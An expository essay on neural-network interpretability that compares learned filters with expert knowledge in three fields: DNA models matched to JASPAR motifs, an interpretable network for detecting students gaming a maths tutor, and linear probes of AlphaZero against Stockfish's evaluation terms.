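A first-layer filter in a DNA network has the same shape as a position weight matrix, a table that describes a protein's binding pattern. Both have one column for each position in a short stretch of DNA and one row for each of the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists keep thousands of these matrices in public databases, so a researcher can check whether a learned filter matches a known protein's pattern. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, tested this comparison on artificial DNA, where they knew in advance which patterns a network had to find. Some of their networks detected the patterns almost perfectly with first-layer filters that looked nothing like them.

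### Turning a filter into a matrix

A transcription factor binds to many slightly different DNA sequences, and the pattern they share is its motif. To feed DNA into a network, a program turns each letter into four numbers, a one for the letter that is present and zeros for the other three. The zeros cancel all but one weight in each column of the filter, so the output is the sum of one weight per position, just like the score from a position weight matrix. Take this three-letter filter:

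| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| G | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| T | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The filter outputs 6 on GTG, 5 on GTC and 4 on GAG. Trained weights can have any scale, so Koo and Eddy converted each filter into letter frequencies before comparing it with known motifs. They ran the filter over every test sequence, found its strongest output in each, and discarded sequences where that output was below 70% of the filter's highest possible output. They then took the piece of DNA that produced the strongest output in each remaining sequence, lined up the pieces and counted the letters at each position.

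The highest possible output in the example is 6, so the threshold is 4.2. GTG and GTC pass, and GAG does not. If 60 sequences contribute GTG and 20 contribute GTC, the third column comes out as 75% G and 25% C. Researchers usually draw the result as a sequence logo, a stack of letters at each position with a height in bits of

I = 2 + Σ p(n) · log₂ p(n)

where p(n) is the frequency of letter n. A position that always holds the same letter gets 2 bits, and one where all four letters are equally common gets 0. The third position in the example gets 1.19.

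This matrix describes the DNA that activates the filter most strongly, so the method is partly a response comparison. The result also depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 85% would exclude GTC, and the same filter would seem to accept only GTG.

### Searching JASPAR with Tomtom

The usual program for comparing a new matrix with those in the JASPAR database is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*. It has to allow for shifts, and for DNA's two strands, which run in opposite directions and pair A with T and C with G. A protein that binds to GTG on one strand therefore faces CAC on the other. The search has four steps:

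1. Tomtom slides the new matrix along a known one, in both orientations, and adds up the similarity of the overlapping columns at each alignment.
2. It converts each total into a P-value, the probability of a total at least that high by chance.
3. It takes the smallest P-value, P, and corrects it for the number of alignments tried, N, using 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.
4. It multiplies the result by the number of motifs in the database. This gives the E-value, the number of equally good matches to expect in a randomised database of the same size.

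Whether a filter "matches a known motif" depends partly on the size of the database. Suppose the best of 40 alignments has a P-value of 0.00001, which becomes about 0.0004 after correcting for the number of alignments. JASPAR's core collection now has 1,019 vertebrate profiles, so a search of those gives an E-value of about 0.41. Koo and Eddy required 0.1 or less, so this would not count as a match. In 2007, when the core collection held 107 motifs, the same alignment would have had an E-value of 0.04 and passed.

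At a cutoff of 0.1, we would also expect up to about three chance matches among 30 filters with no real pattern.

### Two filters and three patterns

Koo and Eddy explain the effect of pooling with a toy network whose first layer has two filters, one for CAC and one for GTG. The network has to distinguish the patterns CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter. Every pattern contains both CAC and GTG, so only their order and spacing differ.

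With max pooling over windows of three letters, each filter passes on one number per window. In CACGTG, the GTG piece starts three letters after the CAC piece, so its peak always falls exactly one window later. In the table, 1 marks a window with a strong response:

| Pattern | CAC filter, windows of 3 | GTG filter, windows of 3 | Both filters, one window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 |
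| GTGCAC | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| CACNNNGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |

A second-layer filter that covers three small windows can recognise any of these arrangements, so the network can assemble the whole motif from its parts. With windows of 20 letters, both peaks usually fall in the same window, and the second layer cannot distinguish the three patterns. The network can then tell them apart only if its first-layer filters contain more of each pattern.

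Small windows still leave some ambiguity. In CACNGTG, the second piece starts four letters after the first, so in two of the three possible alignments with the windows, the peaks are one window apart, just as they are for CACGTG. A network can avoid this ambiguity by learning more letters in each filter or by using more filters.

Once the network classifies well, the error is small and training barely changes the weights. So if the second layer can assemble motifs from fragments, training does not push the first-layer filters to represent whole motifs.

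### Planted motifs with 12 known answers

To test this explanation, Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each. They drew the motifs from JASPAR matrices for 12 transcription factors. For each sequence, the networks made 12 yes-or-no predictions, one for each factor.

Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, followed by max pooling, a second layer of 128 filters, more pooling and a final classifier. The researchers varied the first pooling window from 1 (no pooling) to 100 letters and adjusted the second so that the final classifier always received the same number of inputs.

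| First pooling window | Average AUC | Filters matching anything in JASPAR | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The percentages are averages over five training runs, with 150 filters in total. About one of those filters matched a planted motif when the window was 2, compared with 147 when it was 25. The two networks had nearly the same AUC, so this difference could not be detected from their accuracy.

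At window sizes 1 and 2, 24% of filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but almost all of these matches were to motifs that the researchers had not planted. Some were probably chance matches, and others may come from fragments that happen to resemble part of an unrelated motif. On real DNA, where nobody knows all the relevant motifs, a researcher could easily have reported these matches as discoveries. Koo and Eddy conclude that a database match does not reliably show that a network has learned a relevant motif.

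The networks with small windows learned the motifs in a later layer. When there was no pooling after the first layer, Koo and Eddy could convert second-layer filters into matrices in the same way, and 84.7% of those filters matched a planted motif. When they added a third layer and moved the heavy pooling after it, 0% of filters matched in the first layer, 0.6% in the second and 89.1% in the third. Whole motifs appeared in the last layer before the heavy pooling, which discards detailed positions.

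All these networks started from random weights, so the matches cannot be left over from initialisation, as they can in speech networks that start on the mel scale. A filter that matches a planted motif therefore learned it during training, but the architecture determined whether the motif would appear in a single first-layer filter, where a researcher would look for it.

### Filter width and number of filters

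Further variations show which part of the architecture matters:

| Network | Average AUC | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of 50 that overlap, starting every 2 letters | 0.921 | 89.3% |
| Windows of 2, second-layer filters only 1 position wide | 0.969 | 74.7% |
| Filters 9 letters wide, windows of 4 | 0.954 | 3.3% |
| Filters 9 letters wide, windows of 25 | 0.958 | 98.0% |
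| Filters 3 letters wide, windows of 2 | 0.968 | 0% |
| Filters 3 letters wide, windows of 50 | 0.648 | 0% |

The overlapping windows pass on as many numbers as windows of 2 do, but each number could come from anywhere in a stretch of 50 letters. Most filters still learned whole motifs, so they do this because position is lost rather than because the output is smaller. Second-layer filters one position wide also led to whole motifs despite the small windows, because they cannot combine fragments from neighbouring windows. For this network and the two with nine-letter filters, the match rates in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but the contrasts are the same.

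Filter width mattered less than many designers had assumed. They chose wide filters hoping to capture whole motifs, but 19-letter filters followed by small windows learned only fragments. Nearly all nine-letter filters followed by large windows matched a planted motif, although these filters held only part of the longer motifs. A statistically significant match therefore does not mean that the filter contains the complete motif. Three-letter filters worked well when the next layer could assemble their outputs and badly when it could not.

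When Koo and Eddy increased the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 with windows of 25, the share that matched a planted motif fell from 98.0% to 88.7%. They suggest that some filters start closer to a useful pattern and learn it first, which leaves the others with little error to correct. The number of filters per motif also varied, even though no motif was more common than the others by design. Several filters may match the same motif only because it is easy to find from a random start, not because it is important.

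### Real binding data

Koo and Eddy then trained the same networks on 1,000-letter sequences of human DNA. The data for the same 12 transcription factors came from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method for finding where a protein binds to the genome. Nobody knows every pattern that matters in real DNA, so the researchers counted a match as relevant if it was to a known motif of one of the 12 proteins.

| First pooling window | Average AUC | Filters matching anything in JASPAR | Filters matching a relevant motif |
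|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.911 | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.907 | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| 25 | 0.903 | 93.3% | 74.7% |
| 100 | 0.889 | 87.3% | 74.0% |

The pattern is the same but less extreme. Without pooling after the first layer, 62.5% of second-layer filters matched a relevant motif, compared with 2.0% of first-layer filters.

This time the networks with readable filters were slightly less accurate. Real DNA contains many more useful patterns than the artificial sequences, and a network that uses a whole filter for each pattern soon runs out. With 120 filters instead of 30, the network with windows of 25 reached an AUC of 0.920, about the same as the best network whose filters learned fragments. Koo and Eddy also report that more of its filters matched relevant motifs, but the match rates in their table for 60, 90 and 120 filters are identical to those for the artificial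 data, which suggests a copying error.

Zeng, Park and Nakai (2021), in *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method*, varied the pooling windows in the same way for a different task, distinguishing two kinds of regulatory DNA. The AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 on both datasets. They took the small peak at a window of 10 as a sign that this size helps a network capture motifs, but did not compare the filters with known motifs. Koo and Eddy's results show that such small differences in accuracy are weak evidence of what the filters contain.

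### Networks designed to have readable filters

A network can learn whole motifs in its first layer without large pooling windows. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, replaced the first layer's ReLU with an exponential function. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (2023) reports that with this change, even a deep network that normally learns motif fragments learns clear motifs in its first layer.

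A likely reason is that the exponential greatly favours complete matches. Suppose a whole motif scores 6 and each half scores 3. After ReLU, two separate halves add up to 6, the same as one whole motif. After the exponential, the whole motif gives e⁶ ≈ 403, and the two halves together give 2e³ ≈ 40.

*ExplaiNN* (2023) describes a network that also uses exponentials, but each first-layer filter feeds its own small network, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these networks' outputs. This means later layers cannot assemble a motif from two filters, and a user can see how much each filter contributes.

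*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a penalty to the training objective that rises when two filters respond to the same letters. This makes filters less likely to share or duplicate a motif. On binding data for the protein FOXA2, four of the resulting filters had a relevant motif as their closest match in the database, compared with two in a standard network.

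The later layers of this network combine motifs by position. For the protein REST, they recovered a known arrangement in which the two halves of the motif lie either side by side or about 9 to 14 letters apart. The toy patterns CACGTG and CACNNNGTG also differ in the spacing between their halves. Even with the penalty, the network can split a long motif between two filters.

### Motifs from the whole network

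Other methods identify which letters of the input affect the final prediction, so they don't require knowing which layer holds a motif. The most direct, in silico mutagenesis, changes each letter in turn and records how much the output changes. A faster method, DeepLIFT, compares the sequence with a reference sequence and divides the difference in output among the letters.

These scores apply to one sequence at a time and are noisy, so a program called TF-MoDISco cuts out the high-scoring stretches from many sequences, groups similar ones, and averages each group into a motif. Researchers now often use Tomtom to compare these motifs, instead of filters, with the JASPAR database. *Tomtom-lite* (Schreiber, 2025) describes a faster version of Tomtom that labelled 634,776 high-scoring stretches in about 20 minutes.

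Such labels can rest on quite weak matches. The immune regulation study *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) accepted matches with a P-value of up to 0.01. Its search used a database version with 879 vertebrate profiles, so a random stretch of DNA could match about nine of them by chance before any further filtering. Koo and Eddy's E-value limit was far stricter.

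Tomtom can also miss a correct match. *TPCAV* (Yang and Mahony, 2026) found that some motifs from TF-MoDISco looked like the right protein's motif but had no significant match, possibly because of noise at their edges.

In their own method, Yang and Mahony insert a known motif into random stretches of the genome and train a linear probe to recognise those sequences from the network's activations. They then test whether moving the activations in the probe's direction raises the prediction, which the probe alone cannot show.

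An earlier version of this method wrongly indicated that the protein CTCF's own motif lowered the predicted binding of CTCF. The network had several units that responded to the motif, some positively and some negatively, and the probe had relied on the wrong ones. Removing the correlations between units before training the probe corrected the sign. Correlated inputs cause the same problem when researchers interpret the weights of a linear classifier.

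### Genomic models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still convert filters into matrices. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* (2026) converts the first-layer filters of a new model and also scores individual letters. But most recent work relies on the whole network. JASPAR now includes 1,259 neural networks trained on human ChIP-seq data, along with 353 motif patterns for 240 transcription factors that curators extracted from them using DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco.

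Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated these patterns by matching them with existing matrices, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that networks rediscover known motifs. A correct pattern that resembled no known motif could have failed this check.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract 8,192 features from HyenaDNA, a model trained on the human genome without labels for binding sites. They compared each feature's activity on chromosome 14 with binding sites listed by JASPAR. Some features had fairly high precision, meaning that when they were active, they were usually at a site for a particular protein. Recall, the share of that protein's sites that a feature detected, varied.

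JASPAR predicts those sites by scanning the genome with its matrices, so the study tests agreement with the matrices rather than with measured binding. Some of the thousands of features would also match by chance, and the researchers report no comparison with an untrained model.

A feature's label may not hold in every genome. Evo 2, a larger DNA model, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* (2026) reports that this feature marks prophages cleanly in some genomes but is noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

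Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements of gene activity. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) used in silico mutagenesis to examine how single-letter changes affect its predictions. They drew the results as sequence logos and labelled them with JASPAR matrices. In the logos, some of the changes appear to create or disrupt a binding motif.

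In *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* (2026), Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues tested whether a match to a JASPAR matrix predicts an effect on the model's output. They scanned the region around one gene for the motif of the protein CEBPB, using a lenient threshold, and found 11 candidates. They deleted each from the input and measured the change in a predicted chemical mark of active DNA. For comparison, they deleted random nearby stretches of the same length.

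Only three of the 11 deletions had an effect outside the range of 95% of the random deletions. Two lowered the predicted mark by about 17% and 18%, and one raised it by about 16%. With 11 tests at this threshold, about half a false positive is expected, so one of the three could be due to chance. In a related cell line, removing CEBPB in the laboratory also reduced the mark at the key activating sites.

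Deleting the closest match to the CEBPB matrix had no clear effect on the mark, while the two deletions that lowered the mark removed much weaker matches. A standard search threshold would have kept the closest match and rejected the other two.

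## Student-behaviour networks: learned filters and an expert's patterns

In 2025, Pinto and Paquette trained a network whose filters have the same form as an expert's rules, so the two can be compared directly. DNA filters, by contrast, have to be converted into letter frequencies before researchers can compare them with known motifs. The network detects students who exploit an educational program's hints and feedback, and does so about as well as the expert's rules. Its filters are easy to read, but none of them is one of the expert's rules.

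### The expert's 13 patterns

"Gaming the system" means trying to succeed in a learning program by exploiting how it works instead of learning the material. A student might click through the hints until the last one, the "bottom-out hint", gives away the answer, or enter one guess after another. The data come from 59 students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra over a school year. The program sets multi-step mathematics problems and offers hints. Each student action is either a submitted answer or a request for a hint, and an expert labelled short clips of these actions as gaming or not gaming.

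In 2014, Paquette and colleagues tried to capture how an expert recognises gaming. The expert reasoned aloud through a series of clips, and the researchers turned the cues that mattered into yes-or-no features of each action, such as whether an answer is similar to the one before. With more help from the expert, they combined these features into 13 patterns, most often three actions long. Pinto and Paquette give this example:

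1. The student asks for help while searching for the bottom-out hint.
2. The student enters an incorrect answer.
3. The student enters a similar answer, which is also incorrect.

The expert model flags a clip if any of the 13 patterns occurs anywhere in it. It has no other parts, so the patterns fully explain its decisions.

### Penalties that shape the filters

The network's input is a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each of the expert-defined features and a column for each action. Each filter is three actions wide. In an ordinary network, a filter might give one feature a weight of 0.4 and another a weight of −1.3, which is hard to read as a rule. Pinto and Paquette therefore added four penalties to the training error:

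L = prediction error + γ₁·L_bin + γ₂·L_min + γ₃·L_sub + γ₄·L_poss

Each γ sets the strength of one penalty.

| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| L_bin | Weights other than 0 and 1 |
| L_min | Many active features (weights of 1) in one action |
| L_sub | More than one submission type in one action (help, correct or incorrect) |
| L_poss | Combinations that cannot occur, such as a hint-related and an answer-related feature in one action |

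The first penalty adds up |w² − w| over all the weights. Each term is zero when its weight is 0 or 1, and between those values it peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 0.5. To move from near 0 to 1, a weight has to cross that peak, and the penalty pushes it back towards 0 until it does. This probably explains why the weights had difficulty changing when Pinto and Paquette introduced the penalty too early. They got the best results by increasing each penalty gradually and introducing this one last.

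Jiang and Bosch (2021) introduced the penalty in *Predictive Sequential Pattern Mining via Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* and had the same difficulty. Their networks often satisfied the penalties immediately and then stopped improving, so they trained without penalties for five passes through the data and then increased them over the next ten. They used the filters' outputs to predict students' grades in seven Open University courses. The correlation between predicted and actual grades averaged 0.47 with both constrained and ordinary filters, so making the filters readable did not reduce average accuracy in this test.

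### A complete match

Suppose a filter has learned the expert's example. It has five active features: "help" and "searching for the bottom-out hint" in the first column, "incorrect" in the second, and "similar answer" and "incorrect" in the third. All its other weights are 0. Now take a clip with these actions:

1. A correct answer
2. A request for help, while searching for the bottom-out hint
3. An incorrect answer
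4. A similar incorrect answer
5. A correct answer

The network adds a blank action at each end, so the filter has five positions:

| Actions under the filter | Active features found | Output |
|---|---|---|
| blank, 1, 2 | None | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | "Incorrect" in the third column | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | All five | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | "Incorrect" in the second column | 1 |
| 4, 5, blank | None | 0 |

Max pooling keeps the 5. The network divides it by the number of active features, which gives z = 5/5 = 1, and applies a steep S-shaped function:

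a = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(z − 0.99)))

With t = 1,000, for example, z = 1 makes a almost exactly 1. If the fourth action had been a completely different incorrect answer, the highest output would have been 4, so z would be 0.8 and a would be practically 0. The filter therefore fires only if every active feature is present.

A weight of 0 means the feature may be present or absent. A filter can require an absence only if the experts defined a feature for that absence, such as "did not read the error message".

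The last step takes a weighted average of a across all the filters, strongly favouring the largest value. The result is close to 1 if any filter fires and close to 0 otherwise. The network therefore flags a clip if at least one filter matches completely, which is the same logic as the expert model. All the trained weights in the final model are in the filters. An ordinary network would also have trained weights after the filters, and an explanation would have to include them.

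### From 102,400 filters to 132

The steep function makes training difficult. It is almost flat except near z = 0.99, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Pinto and Paquette found that training stalled when they combined this function with the 0-or-1 penalty. To get around this, they trained the network for 50 rounds of 200 passes through the data. After each round, they gave new starting weights to empty filters and to filters with a precision below 0.3, meaning that fewer than 30% of the clips the filter flagged were really gaming.

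The network had 2,048 filters, so the 50 rounds produced 102,400 in total. The researchers reduced this number in several steps:

| Step | Filters left |
|---|---|
| All filters from all rounds | 102,400 |
| Precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,359 |
| Redundant filters removed | 210 |
| Best set on separate validation clips | 132 |

A filter is redundant if its active features include all those of another filter. For example, a filter might require only two of the five features in the filter above, "help" followed by "incorrect". This shorter filter matches whenever the longer one does, so removing the longer one changes no decision. The researchers therefore kept the shorter, more general filter.

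Pinto and Paquette were surprised that so few of the filters were unique. They suggest that the constraints may have been too restrictive, so that training kept reaching the same solutions. But much of the repetition comes from the procedure. A filter that passed the precision test stayed in the network for the next round, and the researchers saved it again, so the 25,981 filters are not independent discoveries of the same patterns.

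### Accuracy compared with the expert model

The researchers compared the two models by Cohen's kappa, which allows for the rarity of gaming by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of clips on which the model and the labels agree, and p_e is the share expected if the model gave the same number of "yes" answers at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

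The network's published scores on its 2,170 test clips correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Labelled as gaming | Labelled as not gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the network | 57 | 119 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 1,916 |

The network agrees with the labels on 90.9% of clips, and chance agreement would be 86.7%, so kappa is about 0.32.

| Model | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.528 |
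| Network's 132 filters | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.422 |

Pinto and Paquette attribute the network's lower recall and slightly higher precision to the larger number of active features in its filters. Each filter is harder to satisfy, so the network raises fewer false alarms but misses more gaming.

The difference in kappa is too small to matter. If the network had caught two more gaming clips, its kappa would have matched the expert model's 0.330. The two models may also have been tested on different sets of clips. The network's set contains only clips of exactly five actions, and about 6.2% of them are gaming. The expert model's three scores are more consistent with each other if 6.8% of its test clips are gaming, which is the share in the full dataset.

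The network's kappa fell by 0.222, from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.319 on the test clips. The expert model's fell by 0.100, from 0.430 to 0.330. The network's larger fall suggests that some of its filters fit chance patterns in the training data, although Pinto and Paquette argue that the test result shows the network did not overfit.

An earlier machine-learning model, trained on the same labels but without the features from the expert analysis, had a test kappa of 0.218. A later group of simple classifiers that used features derived from that analysis reached 0.376, higher than both the expert's patterns and the network. The models differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that the expert's choice of features matters at least as much to performance as the exact patterns built from them.

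The network's test AUC of 0.847 is harder to reconcile with the rule that only complete matches count. If the output were just yes or no, the recall and false-alarm rate in the table would give an AUC of about 0.68. The higher figure suggests that the network also ranks partial matches that fall below the threshold for flagging a clip. If so, the matching filter explains why a clip was flagged, but filters that nearly matched also affect how the network ranks the unflagged clips.

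### What an edit distance of 13.5 means

Pinto and Paquette compared the 132 filters with the expert's patterns by edit distance, the number of weights that must flip between 0 and 1 to turn one into the other. The comparison required patterns three actions wide, so they first added a blank action to the expert's two-action patterns and cut the four-action ones into overlapping pieces, which the expert might no longer accept as signs of gaming.

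The average distance was 13.5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. No filter was identical to an expert pattern, and only three pairs were 3 to 5 edits apart. The researchers conclude that the learned filters differ considerably from the expert's patterns.

Much of that distance comes from the number of active features. The learned filters have 12.0 on average, compared with 4.9 for the expert's three-action patterns. If filter A has |A| active features, pattern B has |B|, and they share |A ∩ B|, the distance between them is

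d = |A| + |B| − 2·|A ∩ B|

A learned filter of average size (12.0 features) that contained an entire average expert pattern (4.9 features) would still be 12.0 − 4.9 = 7.1 edits away from it. The reported average of 13.5 edits implies an overlap of (12.0 + 4.9 − 13.5) / 2 = 1.7 features, so a typical learned filter shares about a third of a typical expert pattern's features. This is a real mismatch, but it is less extreme than 13.5 edits sounds for a pattern with only five features.

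The average distance between learned filters is 12.9, almost as much as their distance to the expert's patterns. However, two learned filters of average size share about 5.5 of their 12 features, so they resemble each other much more than the similar distances suggest.

Averaging over all pairs also makes a match hard to see. If a network's filters matched the 13 patterns exactly, each filter would be at distance 0 from one pattern and several edits from the other 12, so the average would still be well above zero. The distance from each filter to its nearest expert pattern would be more informative.

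The setup also made it hard for the network to learn the expert's patterns exactly. The network's filters could not represent a four-action pattern. The researchers discarded filters with a precision below 0.3, and the full expert model had a test precision of only 0.307, so some of its individual patterns might have fallen below that cutoff.

### Which students are flagged

Edit distance is a form of weight comparison, and it can be a poor guide to how filters behave. These pairs of small filters show how the two can come apart (an arrow separates consecutive actions):

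| Filter A | Filter B | Edit distance | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help → incorrect, in columns 1 and 2 | Help → incorrect, in columns 2 and 3 | 4 | The same clips |
| Searching for the bottom-out hint | The same, plus "help" | 1 | The same clips |
| Help → incorrect | Help → correct | 2 | Never for the same two actions |
| Help → incorrect | The five-feature expert example | 3 | A flags every clip that B flags, and others |

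In the first pair, max pooling removes the difference in position, and the blank actions at the ends ensure that both filters cover every pair of neighbouring actions. In the second, the extra feature changes nothing, because a student can search for the bottom-out hint only by asking for help. Some of the learned filters' many active features may be redundant in the same way. The filters in the third pair are closer to each other than those in the first, but they detect different behaviour.

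To find out whether the network and the expert model have learned the same thing, we would need to know how many clips both flag. Pinto and Paquette do not report this, and we cannot work it out from the published scores. The two recalls add up to 0.95, so if both apply to the same test clips, the models could in principle catch entirely different cases of gaming, or the expert model could catch every case that the network does. Their similar kappas fit both possibilities.

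Both models flag a clip when any pattern matches, so researchers could check whether the learned filters add anything by combining the 132 filters with the 13 expert patterns and running the full list on the test clips. If recall stayed at 0.528, the filters would catch no gaming that the expert's patterns miss. If recall rose well above that without many more false alarms, the filters would have captured something the expert's patterns left out.

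### Readable filters without a match

A reader can understand one of these filters without finding a matching expert pattern. When the network flags a clip, the filter it matched shows which conditions the clip met. Pinto and Paquette read one filter as describing a student who asked for help while searching for the bottom-out hint, then made a wrong guess that did not repeat an earlier attempt, and finally repeated the previous attempt in the same context without reading the error message. A teacher could check each part of this description against the student's record.

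The filters are readable because the penalties make each one a list of conditions, and those conditions have meaning only because experts defined the features. The same penalties on a network that took in pixels would produce lists of pixels. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that many applications lack carefully designed features. The network also cannot use cues that the experts left out, so it can find new combinations of their features but no new basic features.

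Even when a person can read each filter, the whole model can also be hard to understand. The 132 filters have nearly 1,600 active features in total, compared with fewer than 70 in the expert's 13 patterns. A person can quickly check why the network flagged one clip, but needs much longer to establish that no filter matches another or to summarise what the network classifies as gaming.

### Tests with people

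Pinto and Paquette published the network before testing their explanations on people. Pinto's December 2025 dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, reports two follow-up studies.

In one study, education researchers used the explanations to accurately predict the network's outputs and identify changes that would alter them, whether or not they had experience with machine learning. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch had planned these tasks in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling*. Participants would see a set of filters and a new clip, and decide whether the network would flag it. They would then see a clip with the network's answer and choose which one of several changes would reverse it. The plan was to vary the number of filters to see whether longer lists led to more mistakes.

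These tasks test faithfulness as well as clarity, because a convincing but wrong explanation would lead people to make wrong predictions. Success shows that people can apply the network's rules, but the rules may still describe gaming incorrectly.

The other study addressed that question through an interview with an expert on gaming, who judged most of the learned patterns to be valid signs of gaming even though they were not in the expert model. Pinto takes this as evidence that interpretable networks can help researchers discover new knowledge. If so, many of the mismatches would reflect gaps in the 13 patterns rather than errors by the network.

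A single expert's approval is limited evidence, since people can often find a reason why a pattern makes sense. Pinto and colleagues planned to have the expert explain whether each of the network's patterns made sense, but did not mention mixing in random patterns for comparison. A valid pattern that is missing from the expert model also may not be a discovery. An expert would probably accept a learned filter that contains all the features of an expert pattern plus several more, but the original pattern already flags every clip the filter matches.

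## Chess: AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Pinto and Paquette's network could only combine features that experts had already defined. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and two other board games, instead gives its network the positions of the pieces and a few facts about the state of the game. The network begins with random weights and learns only from games that the program plays against itself, so it cannot pick up human chess concepts by imitating human games.

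In chess, too, people have written their knowledge into computer programs. Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, scores a position with hand-written formulas for king safety, threats and other concepts that players have developed over generations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used these formulas to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

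### Stockfish 8 as a yardstick

These are some of the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation:

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A set value for each piece, which changes with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces that attack squares near the king, the pawns that shelter it, and more |
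| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can advance to attack a stronger piece, and more |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre |

For each term in its evaluation, Stockfish subtracts Black's score from White's, then combines all the terms into a total score. Researchers can compute any of these numbers for any position, so nobody has to label examples by hand. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, most of them simpler, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

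They chose an old version of Stockfish because other writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. Later versions are also less suitable, because their evaluation is partly or wholly a neural network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine at first used its new network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written formulas otherwise.

A developers' note reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) shows that the developers deleted the formulas in July 2023, after the release of version 16. The wiki dates the removal to version 16, but it should be 16.1, which came out in 2024. By the time they were deleted, the formulas made up about a quarter of the program's code and added only about 2 points to its Elo rating, enough to raise its expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 50.3%.

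Stockfish 18, released in 2026, reintroduced human-designed features by adding "Threat Inputs", which describe the pieces under threat, to its network's input layer. The developers chose these inputs, but training determines how much each threat counts.

Researchers also still use the old evaluation terms to describe positions. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) examines when a program should step in to help a human player. For weaker players, those moments correlated strongly with a vulnerable enemy king, possibly because such players need help to finish an attack. The correlation was absent for strong players.

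### A probe for every layer and training step

AlphaZero's network outputs a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move. A search program uses both to explore future moves. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the board's 64 squares.

They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. "Has both bishops", for example, gives 1 or 0, while king safety gives a score on a continuous scale. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict that number from one layer's activations by minimising

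mean of (w·z + b − c)² + λ·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

Here z is the list of activations, c is the concept's true value, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The second part is a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. This limits the probe's ability to work out a concept that the network never computed. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe first passes w·z + b through an S-shaped function.

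The positions came from 100,000 human games. For continuous concepts, each probe trained on 100,000 positions, and the researchers scored it on 30,000 others by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

Suppose three positions have true scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared differences between the true scores and their mean add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an r² of 0. Yes-or-no concepts use a similar scale, on which 90% accuracy counts as 0.8 and guessing counts as 0.

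McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained one set of probes on the raw input instead of the activations. If these probes do as well as those trained on activations, the network has not made the concept easier for a probe to predict. They trained another set to predict random numbers, to check that having 16,384 activations as input does not let a probe fit arbitrary values.

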